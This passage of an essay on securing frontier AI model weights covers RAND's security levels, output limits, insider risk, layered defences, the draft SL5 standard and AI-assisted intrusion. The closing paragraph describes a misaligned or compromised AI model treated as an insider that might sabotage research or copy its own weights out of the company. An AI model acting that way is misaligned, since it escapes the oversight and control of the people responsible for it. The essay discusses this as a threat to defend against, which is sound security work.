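Limits also need to cover total output, not just the output of each account. As another option for SL3, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take the smaller file in two months and the larger one in 20, at 50 gigabytes a month. CISA's red teams took over many machines at once through the software that managed them, so a company should not assume that an intruder will have only one account. At SL4, the limit covers all connections together, and hardware enforces it.

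Such limits are much harder to use on a busy public service. A model that sends its customers a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, sends out a terabyte of text in less than three days. A limit loose enough for this traffic would also let the weights out within days, unless something else checks that what leaves is text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly hurt legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different models, since a company that uses a model only for its own research can accept a far lower limit than one that sells access to millions of people.

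### Start with administrators, or assume they are compromised

People can draw two conclusions for AI companies from the evidence about state intrusions.

One implication is that a company should prioritize protecting administrators' credentials. States tend to take the easiest route that works, which for Volt Typhoon and sometimes the SVR was a stolen or guessed login. In RAND's categories, the most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful with top priority, so most operations against an AI company should be standard ones, which closing that route might defeat. RAND's experts also agreed overwhelmingly that modern, well-run security foundations matter, because a security team needs them to control its systems and respond to intrusions. A company can buy dedicated workstations now, whereas some of what SL5 requires does not exist yet.

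A company aiming for SL4 or SL5 should also assume that an intruder already controls an administrator's machine, and make sure the intruder still can't take the weights. Mandiant's red team took over dedicated workstations through Intune, and the measures that worked in CISA's tests were mostly those that did not depend on the domain.

The risk from insiders strengthens this argument. RAND estimates that a standard state operation has a 60% to 80% chance of getting useful help from an employee through bribery or persuasion, and that a top-priority operation has a chance of more than 80%. These estimates assume an average technology company with only basic security, and the experts' views on such methods varied widely. But even if the true chance is half as high, a company has to plan for an administrator who helps the intruder from his own dedicated workstation.

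Requiring two people to approve an action works only if the intruder cannot control what both of them see. At Bybit, the same altered web page misled everyone who approved the transfer. RAND seems to have had a similar problem in mind at SL4. It asks for a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles weights take effect, so that an intruder who controls several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

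RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would keep the weights safe after all the others had failed. Tiering and dedicated workstations would rarely count as two layers, because an intruder who controls the system that manages the workstations can often defeat both.

Suppose an operator has a 30% chance of defeating any one layer. If the layers are independent, he defeats two of them 9% of the time, four 0.8% of the time and eight less than 0.01% of the time. Now suppose he also has a 5% chance of finding a single management system or person that gets him past every layer. His overall chance is then about 14% with two layers, 5.8% with four and 5.0% with eight. The last four layers add almost no protection unless the company also removes the shared weakness.

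The two conclusions conflict mainly over what to pay for first. The public evidence is better on how states usually begin than on how often they move on to harder methods, which favours starting with administrators. But a company can lose its weights only once, so success against common methods is not a reason to delay other protections. RAND generally recommends completing one level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for companies that need to climb several levels within a few years, which should start early on measures that take years to build. A company close to training a model that a major government would give top priority should probably follow that exception. It should introduce tiering and dedicated workstations immediately, but should not rely on them to keep the weights safe from that government.

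### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's aim as a technical roadmap and standard covering digital, physical, insider and supply-chain security.

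The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) follows the second conclusion closely. It puts all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit inside that network in smaller "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, so researchers must change or stop the debugging sessions that RAND worried about. At least two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

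The draft's limits on outgoing data are meant to protect the weights even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs from it. To keep output small, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave.

The draft also requires AI chips that protect the weights from the host computer they are plugged into. Data arrives encrypted, the chip decrypts it internally, and the host cannot read the chip's memory. An administrator of the host, or an intruder using the administrator's account, would then control a machine that runs the model but cannot read its weights. Commercial chips do not yet fully provide this protection. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of it depends on the host's processor, and the makers' security claims exclude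 physical attacks. Current chips also do not prevent an intruder from combining individually permitted operations into one that leaks the weights.

This design keeps dedicated workstations, but in a stricter form. All access to the isolated network must be on wired equipment in a shielded, guarded room, with at least two authorized people present. Administrators there can't read outside email or browse the web because the network isn't connected to either. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues write that companies will also need most controls from existing high-security standards. The draft therefore doesn't show how much the Task Force values ordinary tiering.

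Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media. This may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

The draft thanks contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA. Their inclusion does not mean that they endorse everything in the draft or that their companies meet it. RAND noted in 2024 that AI companies' safety policies often define security levels by the attackers they should withstand, without setting out concrete measures. The draft supplies many of those measures, but it is only version 0.1, and its long lead times suggest that no company could have met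 it in full when it appeared in March 2026.

### If AI makes intrusion cheaper

Tiering makes breaking in take more work for an operator, and that protection weakens if AI reduces the work needed. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay that proposes a national effort to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models were already automating phishing emails tailored to their targets.

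In the earlier example of ten operations with different budgets, tiering stopped seven by raising the cost of the cheapest route from 1 unit to 5. If AI then halves the cost of every route, the cheapest falls to 2.5 units and seven of the ten can go ahead. If AI cuts costs to a tenth, all ten can go ahead, even though tiering still makes the intrusion five times as expensive as it would otherwise be.

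For well-equipped states, part of this has already happened without AI. RAND cautions against judging security by what an attack would cost from scratch, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over the Chrome browser. A state that has already paid for such a tool can reuse it for much less, although each use risks exposing it. AI may therefore change more for criminals and smaller states, which could begin using methods that RAND assigned to its higher categories. RAND's estimates describe what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, so companies should not treat them as fixed.

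AI makes some parts of an intrusion easier than others. It can write phishing emails, search a network for passwords and try one route after another, but it can't move data through a cable faster than the hardware allows, and getting into a guarded room will still be hard. Limits on outgoing data and isolated networks should therefore lose less of their effectiveness than controls that work mainly by requiring patience and skilled labour from an intruder.

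The public tests of AI intruders provide little evidence about tiering with good monitoring, since nobody was defending the simulated domain in the test that Help Net Security described. If someone is watching, rapid attempts may expose the intruder. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing an alert, for example, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of causing at least one. A company that can cut off outgoing data within minutes may then still save its weights, but one that takes a day to respond probably won't.

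AI systems may also be inside the network already. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a company whose models do AI research largely by themselves. They treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out, though their draft does not yet include measures specifically for this. Such a model logs in as a program, so a dedicated workstation for administrators will not help. Intruders at Cloudflare and Microsoft used programs' accounts to get around controls built for people, and an AI company that gives its models broad rights over a cluster would create many more of these accounts. The company can limit what each account may do and keep the weights out of reach of all of them.
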